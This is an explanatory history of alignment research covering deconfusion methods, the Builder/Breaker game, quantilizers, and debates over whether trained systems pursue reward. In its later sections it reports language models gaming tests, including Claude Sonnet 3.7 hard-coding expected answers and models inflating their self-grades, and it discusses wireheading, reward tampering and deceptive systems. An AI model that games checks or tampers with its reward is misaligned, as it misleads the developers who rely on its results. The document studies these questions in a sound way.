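Shimi knew that readers would find all this fuzzy, but he claimed that deconfusion is easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research. He judged a handle by whether it fits the intuitions people started with and whether it helps with the application. A language succeeds if people can use it to build the handles they wanted, and those handles must then meet the same two criteria. A translation may be a handle or a component of one, and he judged it in the same way.

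Everything therefore depends on the two questions about handles, and each has a weakness. Intuitions are a poor standard when they contradict each other, which is one of Shimi's signs of confusion, because no definition can fit them all and someone has to decide which ones to give up. Usefulness is a better test, but only for a researcher who has chosen a demanding application. One who wanted only to satisfy her curiosity can declare success whenever she feels satisfied. Shimi was right that a definite proposal is easier to criticize than vague intuitions, as he had found with his formulas for goal-directedness.

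Shimi applied the test of usefulness to his own account and wrote that it "hasn't paid enough rent yet" to count as a definition of deconfusion. When a reader joked that he should have called the post "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'", he replied that this had been the original title, but that he had dropped it after talking to Soares because the account had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do. He hoped further work would change this and might eventually lead to a sort of textbook.

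Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked whether there was any good alignment research that Shimi did not classify as deconfusion. Shimi had found deconfusion in arguments about AI risk, stories of failure, components of safety proposals and a cooking class. He answered that proposed solutions to alignment are mostly problem-solving, even if they begin with some deconfusion. One example was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Research into the inner workings of neural networks may also need deconfusion to establish what to look for, but the search itself is not deconfusion.

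His third category was research that uses a concept after someone has defined it. Shimi counted Turner's definition of power as deconfusion, but mostly not Turner's use of that definition to study power-seeking. He said the same of Wentworth's work on the natural abstraction hypothesis. A researcher's project can therefore move between deconfusion and other research without changing its subject. This makes the term narrower than it first appears, though Shimi added that deconfusion almost always plays some part in alignment research because the field has no shared paradigm.

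The Alignment Forum lists five posts that mention Shimi's account, including two he wrote in August, on goal-directedness and on the dangers of formalizing too early.

### Two traps

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, from August 2021, is more practical because Shimi was describing his own mistakes. He began with a researcher whose argument seemed convincing yesterday but no longer works. She can't say exactly why, and has nothing to show anyone. She thinks back enviously to mathematics, where a checked proof stays proved, so she starts writing equations in her notebook.

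Shimi called the first trap obsessive formalization. The researcher quickly produces a formula, is relieved to be doing mathematics again, and studies the formula instead of the idea she wanted to understand. His four numbers for goal-directedness were his main example. He knew no complete cure, since people like him get attached to any formalization they build, but he offered some precautions, several of them from other researchers:

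- Distrust the feeling of certainty that a clean formula produces.
- Imagine that the formula has turned out to be wrong, and look for the place where it failed. Shimi had searched for cases in which his measure could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite.
- Refuse to write mathematics for a while. Scott Garrabrant told him that he deliberately kept ideas vague until they settled into their final form.
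- Formalize the concept for one application at a time, and try to unify the results later.
- Build several toy models, preferably ones that contradict each other, so that it becomes impossible simply to adopt the first.

Wentworth, whose advice was the basis for the fourth precaution, commented that his rule of three use cases still applied. A reader asked how to choose them, since three similar cases would be little better than one. Wentworth said he looked for cases that felt as different as possible but still seemed to involve the same phenomenon.

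In the second trap, the researcher stays detached from the formula but judges it by the standards of mathematicians, who admire sophisticated objects, elegance and, within limits, generality. Shimi thought deconfusion seldom needs any of these. Turner had analysed power-seeking with simple arguments from symmetry, while Wentworth and Garrabrant had needed little more than diagrams, sets and basic probability. An elegant model that leaves out something essential is worse than a messy one that includes it. And if a problem involves only ordinary geometric space, a researcher gains little from finding the most general kind of space in which her definition works.

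Shimi acknowledged that Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which uses quite advanced mathematics, might be a counterexample. He suggested that its applications might require such mathematics but did not feel qualified to judge. He also granted that advanced mathematics can be crucial for studying a definition once someone has it. Number theorists, for instance, use very sophisticated methods to prove statements that a schoolchild can understand.

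He was partly concerned for newcomers, who saw the published mathematics and thought they had to master a lot of it before they could contribute. But he warned that the advice might harm people trained in philosophy or most of the social sciences, who already tend to be suspicious of formal models, and he encouraged them to build more models.

### Does a finished idea have to be formal?

At the end of August, Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, summarized the lesson as "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". A commenter objected that deconfusion and formalization might not be identical, but someone who is really no longer confused about something should be able to formalize it without much more effort. Someone who can't may be less clear about it than they think. The commenter's examples were Turner's work on power-seeking,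 Wentworth's on abstraction and Garrabrant's on Cartesian frames.

Shimi replied that, of these three, people considered only abstraction completely deconfused. Turner's definition was promising but did not yet clearly apply to every convergent subgoal. Alignment researchers had also made good use of ideas that nobody had fully formalized, such as deception and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. He thought formal work was valuable because researchers constantly compared it with informal intuitions, and that this was easy to overlook because the formulas look more serious.

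The commenter then stated the objection more carefully, arguing that a successful and complete deconfusion will, almost by definition, have a natural formalization in which people can recognise the original idea. Writing it down tests understanding, much as writing a program shows a programmer whether she knows how to solve a problem. Even if the program has no practical use, she learns something when it fails to run. So productive research will often generate formulas that look premature or unnecessary to an outsider.

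Shimi agreed with almost all of this, but insisted that an idea can be useful long before it is complete in the commenter's sense, and that many applications never require the last step. Their agreement leaves formalization with a limited role. Failing to formalize an idea is some evidence that a researcher is still confused, but succeeding proves very little, because Shimi himself had produced a precise formula for a concept he did not understand. The commenter had guarded against this by requiring the formula to be natural and to preserve the original idea, but people must still judge both informally.

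Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought Shimi had misdescribed the older tradition. Shimi had contrasted his view with that of a MIRI essay about turning philosophy into mathematics and then into engineering. The essay's main example was Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Bensinger pointed out that Pearl had made people less confused about causality as well as formalizing it, and he agreed that "deconfusion" was the clearer word. Shimi answered that even this success might not be final, because Garrabrant's recent work cast doubt on some of Pearl's assumptions.

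Shimi also had the impression that MIRI had set out to solve every related philosophical problem before building an aligned AI. Bensinger said instead that MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one might align an AGI and had immediately run into "dumb issues with self-reference and counterfactuals". They worked on these issues so that they could return to the sketch. He did not expect decision theory to appear in the final design. He compared the work to designing a chess program while being unsure whether a computer can play chess at all, which suggests that the designer isn't ready to choose a good approach. He also admitted that MIRI had done a terrible job of explaining this.

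If Bensinger's account is accurate, MIRI had an application in Shimi's sense all along and found its confusions by working on that application. Bensinger was on MIRI's staff and gave the account from memory, but it agrees with the guiding question Soares used in 2015, about what researchers still could not do if the challenge were far simpler.

### From concepts to methods

The same post was part of a shift in Shimi's interests from particular concepts to how alignment researchers work. He distinguished conceptual alignment research, which includes deconfusion and finding solutions to the problems it reveals, from applied alignment research, which tests those ideas and adapts existing fields such as machine learning. He argued that the field needs both. With conceptual research alone, people would know what to do but lack the means to do it in time. They could control their systems with applied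 research alone, but would have no principled idea of what to direct them toward.

Shimi used the distinction to answer critics of his earlier proposal for an alignment research journal or conference. They had said that machine learning conferences were becoming more welcoming, but he now thought this was true only of applied research. One critic had himself named logical induction and debate as topics that were very hard to publish. By Shimi's account, applied research had completely overtaken conceptual research in number of people, publications and prestige, partly because it uses skills that universities teach. Conceptual research depended on a trickle of people who had struggled with the Alignment Forum long enough to understand it. He later ran Refine, an incubator for new conceptual researchers.

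Bensinger found the categories of applied and conceptual research awkward for MIRI's 2017 programme, which used software experiments to explore alternatives to existing machine learning. Shimi replied that he was classifying pieces of research, not researchers, so the experiments were applied and the rest was conceptual. He conceded that the experiments lacked the usual advantages of applied work, since they belonged to no accepted paradigm and were hard to publish.

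Shimi continued in a series of posts on what he called epistemic strategies, the ways researchers try to turn their work into knowledge. He collected five of the posts in *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*. The first compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. A doctor could not collect data on such a disease or test drugs against it, and alignment researchers likewise work on a problem that nobody has seen, in a technology that does not exist. The other posts are case studies. Their subjects include Wentworth's selection theorems, Yudkowsky's distinction between deep and shallow knowledge, and the methods of the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

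This was a sensible next step, because he had described the products and checks of deconfusion but said little about why anyone should trust the reasoning in between. It also meant he was now studying other people's methods. The five posts do not include the promised textbook of deconfusion.

### Finding the confused terms

Shimi's method begins once a researcher has an idea she is confused about, but it doesn't help her choose that idea. Alignment researchers could plausibly spend years clarifying "agent", "value", "optimization" or "consciousness". In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggested choosing by trying to solve the whole alignment problem and noticing which words are too unclear to make progress with.

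Demski took the Builder/Breaker game from a document about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The document presents its reasoning as a dialogue. Builder proposes a way to make an AI system safe, and Breaker looks for a case where the proposal fails. Builder then changes the proposal or adds an assumption, and Breaker looks for another failure. Demski saw this as more or less the ordinary method of philosophy, but he thought that making it explicit clarified some things.

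Demski saw the game as cooperative, and both players want to map the possible plans. Breaker guards against accepting a plan that would fail, and Builder guards against rejecting one that could work. They aim for what Demski called a robust plan. The argument for such a plan rests on explicit, plausible assumptions, and as few of them as possible. Each step follows logically, and the conclusion is a safety guarantee worth having.

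In a footnote, he suggested counting how many assumptions could fail without destroying the case for safety. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments, each of which relies on a different pair. If any one assumption is false, the argument that uses the other two still stands, so the safety margin is 1. He warned that people could inflate this number by accepting weak arguments. Even one sound argument, with a margin of zero, would be a great advance.

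In Demski's main example of the game, Builder proposes to train an AI system by rewarding good behaviour. Breaker answers that the system might learn to control the reward itself, which researchers call wireheading. Demski stressed that this is a possibility the feedback cannot rule out, not a prediction. A system that wants to help people and one that wants good feedback may behave identically during training.

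Builder can reply with an idea from Tom Everitt and his colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards only for the situation it is in, so it never gets evidence against the hypothesis that the reward is all that matters. But if people can also rate imaginary situations, they can describe one in which the system tampers with its reward, and rate it badly. Breaker then points out that the system might manipulate the raters. Builder would have to define the ordinary word "manipulation" before going further.

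Demski thought that deconfusion begins when players find that certain terms, such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs", come up again and again, and that they can't add detail to the plan or judge it until they understand those terms better. He proposed an exercise in which a person starts from the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe and plays until she has a vaguely plausible plan in plain English. She then asks which terms she must define more rigorously before she can add detail, tries to define them, and notes whether the definitions contain further terms that confuse her.

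The game also gives a rough sign of progress. Early objections should be broad enough to eliminate many similar plans at once. If Breaker can find only a small technical fault, the plan is probably good enough to state more formally. Formalizing it at that point avoids the first of Shimi's traps.

Demski also started with the whole problem because its parts may not fit together. The field has a list of established sub-problems, but no plan combines their solutions, so a researcher who solves one can't be confident that the solution will be useful. He cited plans by Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah that at least connect the parts, though both were vague and relied on conditions nobody knew how to achieve. One commenter agreed, adding that nobody had yet divided alignment into even two problems that people could work on independently.

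Demski's method gives a better account than Shimi's of when deconfusion has failed. Under his method, a new definition of "agent" has failed if it doesn't help Builder complete or assess any plan that depended on the word. Demski did not want to forbid curiosity, though, and he told readers that they need not abandon a favourite project on consciousness.

### A guarantee without a true name

Demski used quantilizers to show what a good result looks like. Jessica Taylor had proposed them at MIRI in 2015 as a safer alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those a human employee might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its usual probability.

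Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely actions and q is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps the best ten and chooses each with probability 1/10, which is 100 times its ordinary probability of 1/1,000. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If costs are never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour.

Now suppose that one of the 1,000 actions is a disaster that costs $1 million and the others cost nothing. Ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of $1,000. If the score is so badly flawed that it ranks the disaster first, a maximizer would choose it every time and lose $1 million. The quantilizer would choose it one time in ten, for an expected cost of $100,000, which is exactly the limit of 100 times the ordinary cost. If the disaster is not among the ten highest-ranked actions, the quantilizer never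 chooses it.

The designer does not have to define a disaster, because the limit holds for every possible measure of cost, including ones she has not thought of. Demski admired this because each assumption about the meaning of "catastrophe" would have been another chance to be wrong. The remaining assumptions concern ordinary behaviour, and he thought people might be able to make them true. Ordinary behaviour must be very safe. If it leads to catastrophe once in a million decisions, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000, which could still add up to a 10% risk over 1,000 decisions. A smaller q gets better scores but weakens the guarantee. If q is one in a million, the limit in this example reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

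Demski thought this result fell outside Wentworth's account of the purpose of deconfusion. He said that the search for true names "sounds like magic" and was somewhat restrictive, though he did not call it wrong. Unlike a true name, a quantilizer fails under too much optimization, but the theory is valuable because it defines "too much" rigorously and gives the designer a way to stay below it. He preferred to rely on the rough saying that a clearly stated problem is half solved, and to look for descriptions of the world robust enough to use in a robust plan.

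Wentworth could answer that the inequality is itself a kind of true name, since it holds however hard anyone tries to find an exception. But he wanted a target that a powerful system could safely pursue without restraint, while Demski would accept an imperfect target with a reliable limit on how hard the system pursues it. Demski's standard is easier to meet, though it will not satisfy someone who expects developers to build systems that optimize much harder than the limit allows.

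### Turner's complaint

Alex Turner (TurnTrout), who had regretted MIRI's secrecy in 2018, disagreed with Demski in the comments. He thought Builder/Breaker encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem.

Turner imagined developers taking a network that had already learned a great deal from human data and rewarding it for approaching a diamond. Breaker worries that the network will come to care about the reward instead of the diamond. Turner conjectured that such a network would have a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training, so the first corrections would lead it to care about diamonds. Once that motivation was earning the reward, training would put little pressure on the network to care about the reward itself.

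He accepted that this argument might fail. But in his experience, people heard Breaker's objection, concluded that basic reinforcement learning could not work and started designing something very complicated. He wanted them to ask under what conditions the objection is true. If experiments could greatly reduce the uncertainty, rejecting the simple approach was premature.

Demski replied that the game doesn't require people to give up so quickly. Builder can answer a counterexample with the kind of argument Turner had made, and the players can return to a route they had abandoned if every other one looks worse. A counterexample also counts for little if it is improbable enough. Suppose Builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and Breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if everything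 depends on the plan. With a billion coins, Builder can ignore the objection. Demski suggested that Turner might have noticed a flaw in how people, perhaps including Demski himself, apply the method.

He also agreed that Builder's next move could be an experiment. But he admitted to a bias against experiments, because he did not see how to generalize with high confidence from present systems to much more capable ones. He compared this to judging the landscape beyond the next hill by inspecting only the near side. Since humanity might get just one attempt, he wanted the final argument to be very rigorous.

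Turner accepted much of Demski's reply. He said he had been criticising the process as he remembered people practising it, not the ideal version, and agreed that his main point was that experiments can settle some of what the game leaves to argument. A narrower version of his complaint remains, because a method that rewards one player for finding objections may well produce too many of them in practice. Neither Turner nor Demski had evidence beyond personal experience about how often this happens.

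They then played a few rounds themselves. Demski argued that a large enough network may contain, by chance, a small part that already models the training process, so training would have to actively favour the right part. Turner expected early training to build up simple features, such as detectors of edges in images, which would then shape what the network learned later. He also objected that Demski's argument would count against every possible training signal, even a perfect one. Demski said he would change his mind if someone found a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out systems that model their own training. He would then regard the problem of deceptive systems as basically solved, provided the solution was compatible with everything else people want. He knew of no one who had found such a measure, and he doubted that the usual ones would work, since a simple program that predicts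 a lot of data may well contain a model of the world that produced it.

Turner and Demski also disagreed about what it means for an agent to value several things. Turner was not too worried if a system valued reward to some extent, as long as it also valued what people intended. Demski answered that it depends on how the system combines its values. Suppose one value rates outcomes A and B at 1 and 2, while the other rates them at 2 and 1. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, A is worth 1.49 and B 1.51, so a system that maximizes the weighted total always chooses B and ignores the second value completely. A system that treats its values like two parties negotiating on equal terms would toss a coin. Turner expected trained networks to behave more like the second system, because several motives would influence each plan, but Demski was not convinced.

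Both disagreements began as general arguments about method and ended with specific terms that someone would have to clarify, as Demski had said would happen in the game. Later links to his post come largely from people who train or advise researchers. They include links in job advertisements for MATS (a training programme in alignment research), a 2023 exercise for building intuitions about AGI risk, and a November 2025 post advising people who work on the hardest problems of alignment.

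## Posts on optimization and reward in trained systems

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner examined how training affects neural networks, whereas MIRI's researchers had mostly studied ideal agents. Two months later, he relied on the essay when he told Demski that a network rewarded for approaching a diamond might come to care about diamonds and not about the reward. The essay does not use the word "deconfusion", but LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page lists it. Leo Gao in September and Beren Millidge in December of that year wrote about the same subject and put "deconfusing" in their titles. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* had already dealt with a related worry, that an agent inside a network might manipulate the training of the whole network.

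### What a reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Textbooks describe the purpose as maximizing reward. Many people therefore expected that a very capable system trained this way would want reward for its own sake and seize control of whatever dispenses it.

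Turner disagreed. He called a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward, and he argued that training would not usually produce one. His reason was the way the algorithm uses the number. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods he had in mind, the update is

new θ = θ + α × r × ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the network's weights, α for the size of the step, r for the reward and π(a | s) for the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The last factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely.

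Suppose a robot has a single weight, θ = 0, and picks up a piece of trash with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5. If it picks up the trash, the last factor in the update is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with α = 1 a reward of 1 raises the weight to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. A reward of 2 would raise them to 1 and 0.73. The reward determines how far the weight moves, but the robot never observes the reward and needs no concept of it.

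In a large network, reward-based updates strengthen whatever processing led to the action. In a cleaning robot, Turner expected this to be processing such as recognising trash and steering the arm towards it. Thoughts about reward would grow stronger only if the robot already had them and acted on them. By the time it understood the reward button, it would care about tidying, and it could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons. It would therefore leave the button alone, just as people who know what an addictive drug does can decide not to try it.

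Turner agreed that training selects the systems that get the most reward, but said that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a system receives a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours an interest in reward, in the goal and in red things. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but they assume thorough exploration, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

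Turner concluded that designers should treat reward as a tool for shaping a network, not as a statement of what they want. He thought they should ask which rewards build good motives instead of looking for an objective that is safe to maximize. He allowed for exceptions such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by calculating future reward and would certainly seize the reward button, and people who care about pleasure for its own sake. He said he had not analysed language models, which learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay was about methods like REINFORCE, which do not plan with a model of the environment.

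### Was it true, and was it new?

Paul Christiano doubted Turner's prediction. He argued that once a system understands the world well, it will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. For example, if a grader misjudges one task in twenty, a system that only wants to finish tasks loses reward on those tasks that a reward-seeker would get. Another commenter answered that the two motives may coincide early in training, and that a system which comes to want completed tasks then may later be capable enough to protect this motive. They disagreed about whether motives that form early survive further training, which cannot be determined from the update formula.

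Some of the researchers who wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper on mesa-optimizers, were puzzled for a different reason. They thought the paper already contained Turner's basic point, since its account of deceptive systems makes sense only if reward reinforces what is already in the system. Turner replied that few people had really absorbed this, and that even some who called it obvious had not. Richard Ngo thought Turner was overstating both the point and the number of people who had missed it.

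Much of the trouble came from the title, because "optimization target" can mean what the training algorithm is looking for or what the trained system is trying to get. One commenter recommended always saying which. The ambiguity came up again when Turner challenged the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio after a talk. A reader suggested that Bengio had only meant that training searches for high reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that trained systems try to get reward, because Bengio's next slide cited *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues.

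Cohen and colleagues analysed an idealized agent that must infer its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The agent therefore has a reason to take control of the reward. Turner had started from much the same fact, that training cannot separate reward from whatever accompanies it, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Turner's robot has habits that past rewards strengthened, whereas Cohen's agent forms hypotheses about the source of reward and plans accordingly.

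The essay did meet Soares's test that one person should be able to pass a clarification on to another. In a LessWrong review, Olli Järviniemi wrote that he had been able to repeat the terminology of *Risks from Learned Optimization* without understanding it, and that Turner's essay made it clear to him. He later withdrew the review, partly because he did not know the details of the algorithms and partly to conform with people who disagreed with Turner. When Turner asked why, Järviniemi decided he had overreacted and restored it. He added a warning that he now thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely, and that readers could easily have taken his review to mean the opposite.

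In *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023), Max H called Turner's two main claims true and important but wanted to narrow them.

### Wireheading without wanting reward

Gao accepted Turner's main claim but drew a different lesson about wireheading. The usual mathematics treats reward as reaching the agent from outside the world. In reality, the sensors, the program that calculates the reward and the memory register that stores it are physical objects. A system's goal can concern the number in the register or a particular transistor, but these are facts about the world like any others. Gao concluded that reward is not a well-defined thing that such a system could pursue.

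Gao's claim goes further than that of Turner, who thought systems could want reward but usually wouldn't. But it is less reassuring, because a system that cares about having a large number in the register will collect as much reward as possible. A powerful enough training algorithm will therefore tend to select it, whether or not anyone would say it wants reward. Turner had written that wireheading was never a high-probability problem without a specific story about how it would arise. Gao thought it quite probable in some circumstances, depending on how powerful the algorithm is, how easy wireheading is and what kinds of system training favours for other reasons.

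Gao applied the same reasoning to people. The brain's reward circuitry trains the rest of the brain but is much less capable, so people can usually avoid things that would hijack it, except in addiction, when the circuitry overrides the rest of the brain. One commenter objected that an algorithm can reinforce only what a system actually does, so a system that never tries tampering will never learn it. Gao answered that this assumes a weak algorithm that makes small changes to existing behaviour, whereas a stronger one might plan its own experiments. Turner also seems to have commented, agreeing with most of the post but expressing uncertainty about the claim that wireheading is likely.

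In a follow-up, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Gao separated four things that people call wireheading. A robot that earns reward when its camera sees a clean floor can illustrate them:

- **Specification gaming**, also called reward hacking: it sweeps the dirt under a rug.
- **Tampering with the inputs:** it puts a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera.
- **Tampering with the reward function:** it rewrites the program that judges the camera's picture.
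- **Wireheading in the strict sense:** it writes a large number directly into the register that the training algorithm reads.

In specification gaming, the robot has the wrong goal for the real world, while in the other cases its goal no longer concerns the floor at all. A commenter thought that all three kinds of tampering could be solved by having the robot judge its plans by whether its current model of the world predicts a clean floor. Covering the camera would then gain it nothing. Another commenter replied that this works only if the robot already values clean floors, and that a trained robot could value the tampering itself.

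### Searching for an answer or learning one

Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, wanted to clarify whether trained systems optimize for reward and whether language models are likely to become agents. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), he borrowed a distinction from statistics. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to each new problem, while an amortised optimizer learns a mapping from problems to answers and then applies it. Amortising means spreading a cost over time, and the term fits because training takes a lot of computation but each later answer takes little.

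Millidge expressed both as formulas, though a commenter found that his notation confused a network's weights with its answers. The commenter's cleaner version is roughly this:

direct: answer to x = the y that minimizes C(x, y)

amortised: answer to x = f(x; φ), where φ minimizes the average error of f on known pairs of problems and answers.

In chess, x is a position, y a move and C(x, y) a measure of how badly the move turns out. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a program that searches four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, has to consider 30⁴ or 810,000 sequences, and one that searches six moves ahead has to consider 729 million. An amortised player is a neural network with weights φ, trained on many games, that outputs a move immediately from the position. Extra time lets the search program look further ahead but doesn't change the network's move. AlphaGo combined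 the two methods, using networks to suggest promising moves and a search to choose between them. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a similar hybrid that relied mostly on amortised methods.

Millidge thought the arguments about AI risk that began with Yudkowsky concerned a direct optimizer of unlimited power. Such a system can behave quite differently if it gets more computing power, so its safety depends entirely on its objective. An amortised system stays close to what it learned, so its training data matters as much as its reward, and sudden jumps in ability are less likely. He thought amortised systems were probably much safer overall. He also thought that asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 on solving alignment could not work, because the model would imitate what people today imagine such a book would contain.

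The distinction clarifies much of the dispute about reward. Cohen's agent and AIXI are direct optimizers, so reward is their target. Turner's robot is amortised, so reward only shaped its habits. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on LessWrong in October 2024, noted that Turner and the writer Gwern were still arguing about how many algorithms are of each kind. The questioner asked for proofs or experiments showing when an algorithm optimizes for reward.

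Several commenters doubted that amortised systems are safer. One pointed out that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution, and that Millidge had put the main danger, that training might produce a network that runs its own search, in a postscript. Millidge thought this would be difficult for current networks within a single pass from input to output, because they have no loops. Another commenter answered that nobody knows what structure a search requires. Others noted that a language model reads its own earlier output, so it can reason step by step, and that people can build a planner around one. In a 2022 footnote, Millidge had described step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization, and this description applies to any AI agent that plans at length before it acts.

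Another objection was that an amortised system is safe only as long as its data are harmless. Someone with vast computing power would probably use it to let the system gather more experience. If that experience included the dangerous solutions a direct optimizer would have found, the amortised system would learn them too, and removing them from the data might be as hard as removing them from the direct optimizer's search.

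The distinction between direct and amortised optimization can also be tested. A developer who wants better answers from a language model can have it write 100 answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest, which is direct optimization. Or she can train it to produce highly rated answers on the first try, which is amortised optimization. According to one commenter, experiments show that the two methods follow different curves as optimization against a flawed score increases. This difference does not establish that either method is safe.

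A summary called *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* appeared in April 2023. A commenter on it said that a direct optimizer sounded almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The two overlap, but only a mesa-optimizer has to come from training. People can write a direct optimizer, such as a chess program, by hand. A 2024 series applied the distinction between direct and amortized optimization to wisdom.

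### Models that game their grading

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tests. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that returned a test's expected answers without solving the problem. Järviniemi cited this behavior as a real case of reward-seeking. A critic on LessWrong wrote that reward plainly is the target for language models and that this is why they cheat.

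Turner replied in December 2025 that this was specification gaming, and that his essay had been about systems that pursue the reward signal itself. A model may write such code out of a habit that training reinforced, without pursuing reward. He cited an Anthropic experiment that had tried to lead a model in stages to change its own reward function, which the model almost never did. The reply is consistent with what he wrote in 2022, but it makes the essay less comforting, because a developer whose model fakes a test result has much the same problem whether the model is pursuing reward or acting out of habit.

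Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that a system would acquire other motives before it had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. The models may also have picked up the idea that clever AI systems always seek reward, and then behave accordingly. Turner now considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously.

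Unlike most of the people in this history, he said what would prove him wrong. It would take a published case of a system that chooses reward over its task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would have to interfere with the reward signal itself, without having been instructed to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. This is a real test but a narrow one, because a model that did everything it could to please its grader would not count if it left the grading mechanism alone.

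It is also hard to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies models that grade their own work when the grade affects their reward. It sets out conditions under which controlling the grade always yields more reward than focusing on the task, and tests the prediction on two small models. For example, a model whose work deserves 6 out of 10 gains more by awarding itself 10 than by improving the work to a 7. But an update like REINFORCE would encourage generous grading even in a network with no concept of reward, so inflated grades alone could not refute Turner.

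Turner's claim that reward is not by definition the target still holds, because it follows from how the algorithms work. His prediction about the goals of trained systems is weaker than it was in 2022, because language models do not fit the cleaning robot example. People had still not agreed on the vocabulary by March 2026, when a post titled *Confusion around the term reward hacking* appeared on LessWrong.

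### Names that suggest too much

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Turner extended his complaint about the word "reward" to much of the field's language. "Reward" sounds like something a system would want, so he had tried calling it a "cognition-updater" instead. He quoted an old memo about programmers who call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands something. The memo advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understands. Turner thought alignment researchers made the same mistake with "agent", "optimization pressure", "inner goal" and even "power-seeking", the subject of his own earlier research.

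He wrote that people say they are worried about goal-directed optimizers but don't know exactly what these are, and so decide to work on deconfusion. He found "something weird about this sentiment". If people can't say what they are worried about, the worry may come from the term itself. Shimi's later method partly addresses this criticism because it starts from specific arguments about risk. His first year of work on goal-directedness is more open to it, since it began with people's intuitions about the term.

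Commenters on *Dreams of AI alignment* mostly agreed that the terms are suggestive but disagreed about how much damage they do. Turner had added that much of the case for accidents with AI comes down to subtle word games. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI control, disagreed. He said that "reward" could be replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in Ajeya Cotra's well-known argument for AI takeover, and the argument would still hold. Turner thought that without the word it would be harder to justify singling out that particular goal. Replacing a term is one way to check whether an argument depends on it, though the two disagreed about the result in this case.

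Another commenter wanted people to criticize arguments rather than word choice. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average and did not want to have to prove it each time. If a term leads someone to a false step, a critic can spell out what the term means and show the mistake. Others asked for a typical example. If someone says that unbounded optimization wants to take over the world, and gives the example of an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, a critic can ask whether any AI we know how to build would want shoes in that sense. That question is much easier to discuss than a definition of "optimization".

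A commenter also replied that long phrases can hide confusion as well as short ones. Turner had suggested replacing "optimal" with a phrase about maximal expected utility relative to the beliefs one attributes to a system. This phrasing doesn't specify what a belief is or whether the system has any. The commenter feared that precise-sounding language would convince researchers they were no longer confused when they still were. Shimi had given a similar warning about formulas.

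Turner's essay shows how hard it is to keep a distinction clear. It has been among the most widely cited posts on the subject, yet readers repeatedly took it as a prediction that models would not cheat on tests. In 2025 Turner drafted a post admitting that some of the essay's predictions had failed, then remembered that the essay had not been about cheating. He blamed the word "reward" for the confusion.

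## Training programmes for conceptual research: Refine and AFFINE

Shimi and Demski wrote down their methods so that other people could use them. Two programmes provide some evidence about whether newcomers can learn this kind of work in a few weeks or months. Shimi ran Refine, a three-month paid fellowship, at Conjecture in 2022. In spring 2026, Mateusz Bagiński, who works on agent foundations, and his colleagues held AFFINE, a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau.

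### An incubator for new approaches

Shimi explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He did not expect any existing approach to solve alignment completely. He also thought that difficult discoveries in the history of science had often come from many different attempts, including what he called productive mistakes, which are approaches that fall short but give others something to build on. He concluded that alignment needed many more people working from different starting points, and he saw three obstacles:

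- Newcomers usually learn the field from an established researcher and absorb that person's view of the problem, which makes it hard for them to explore a very different one.
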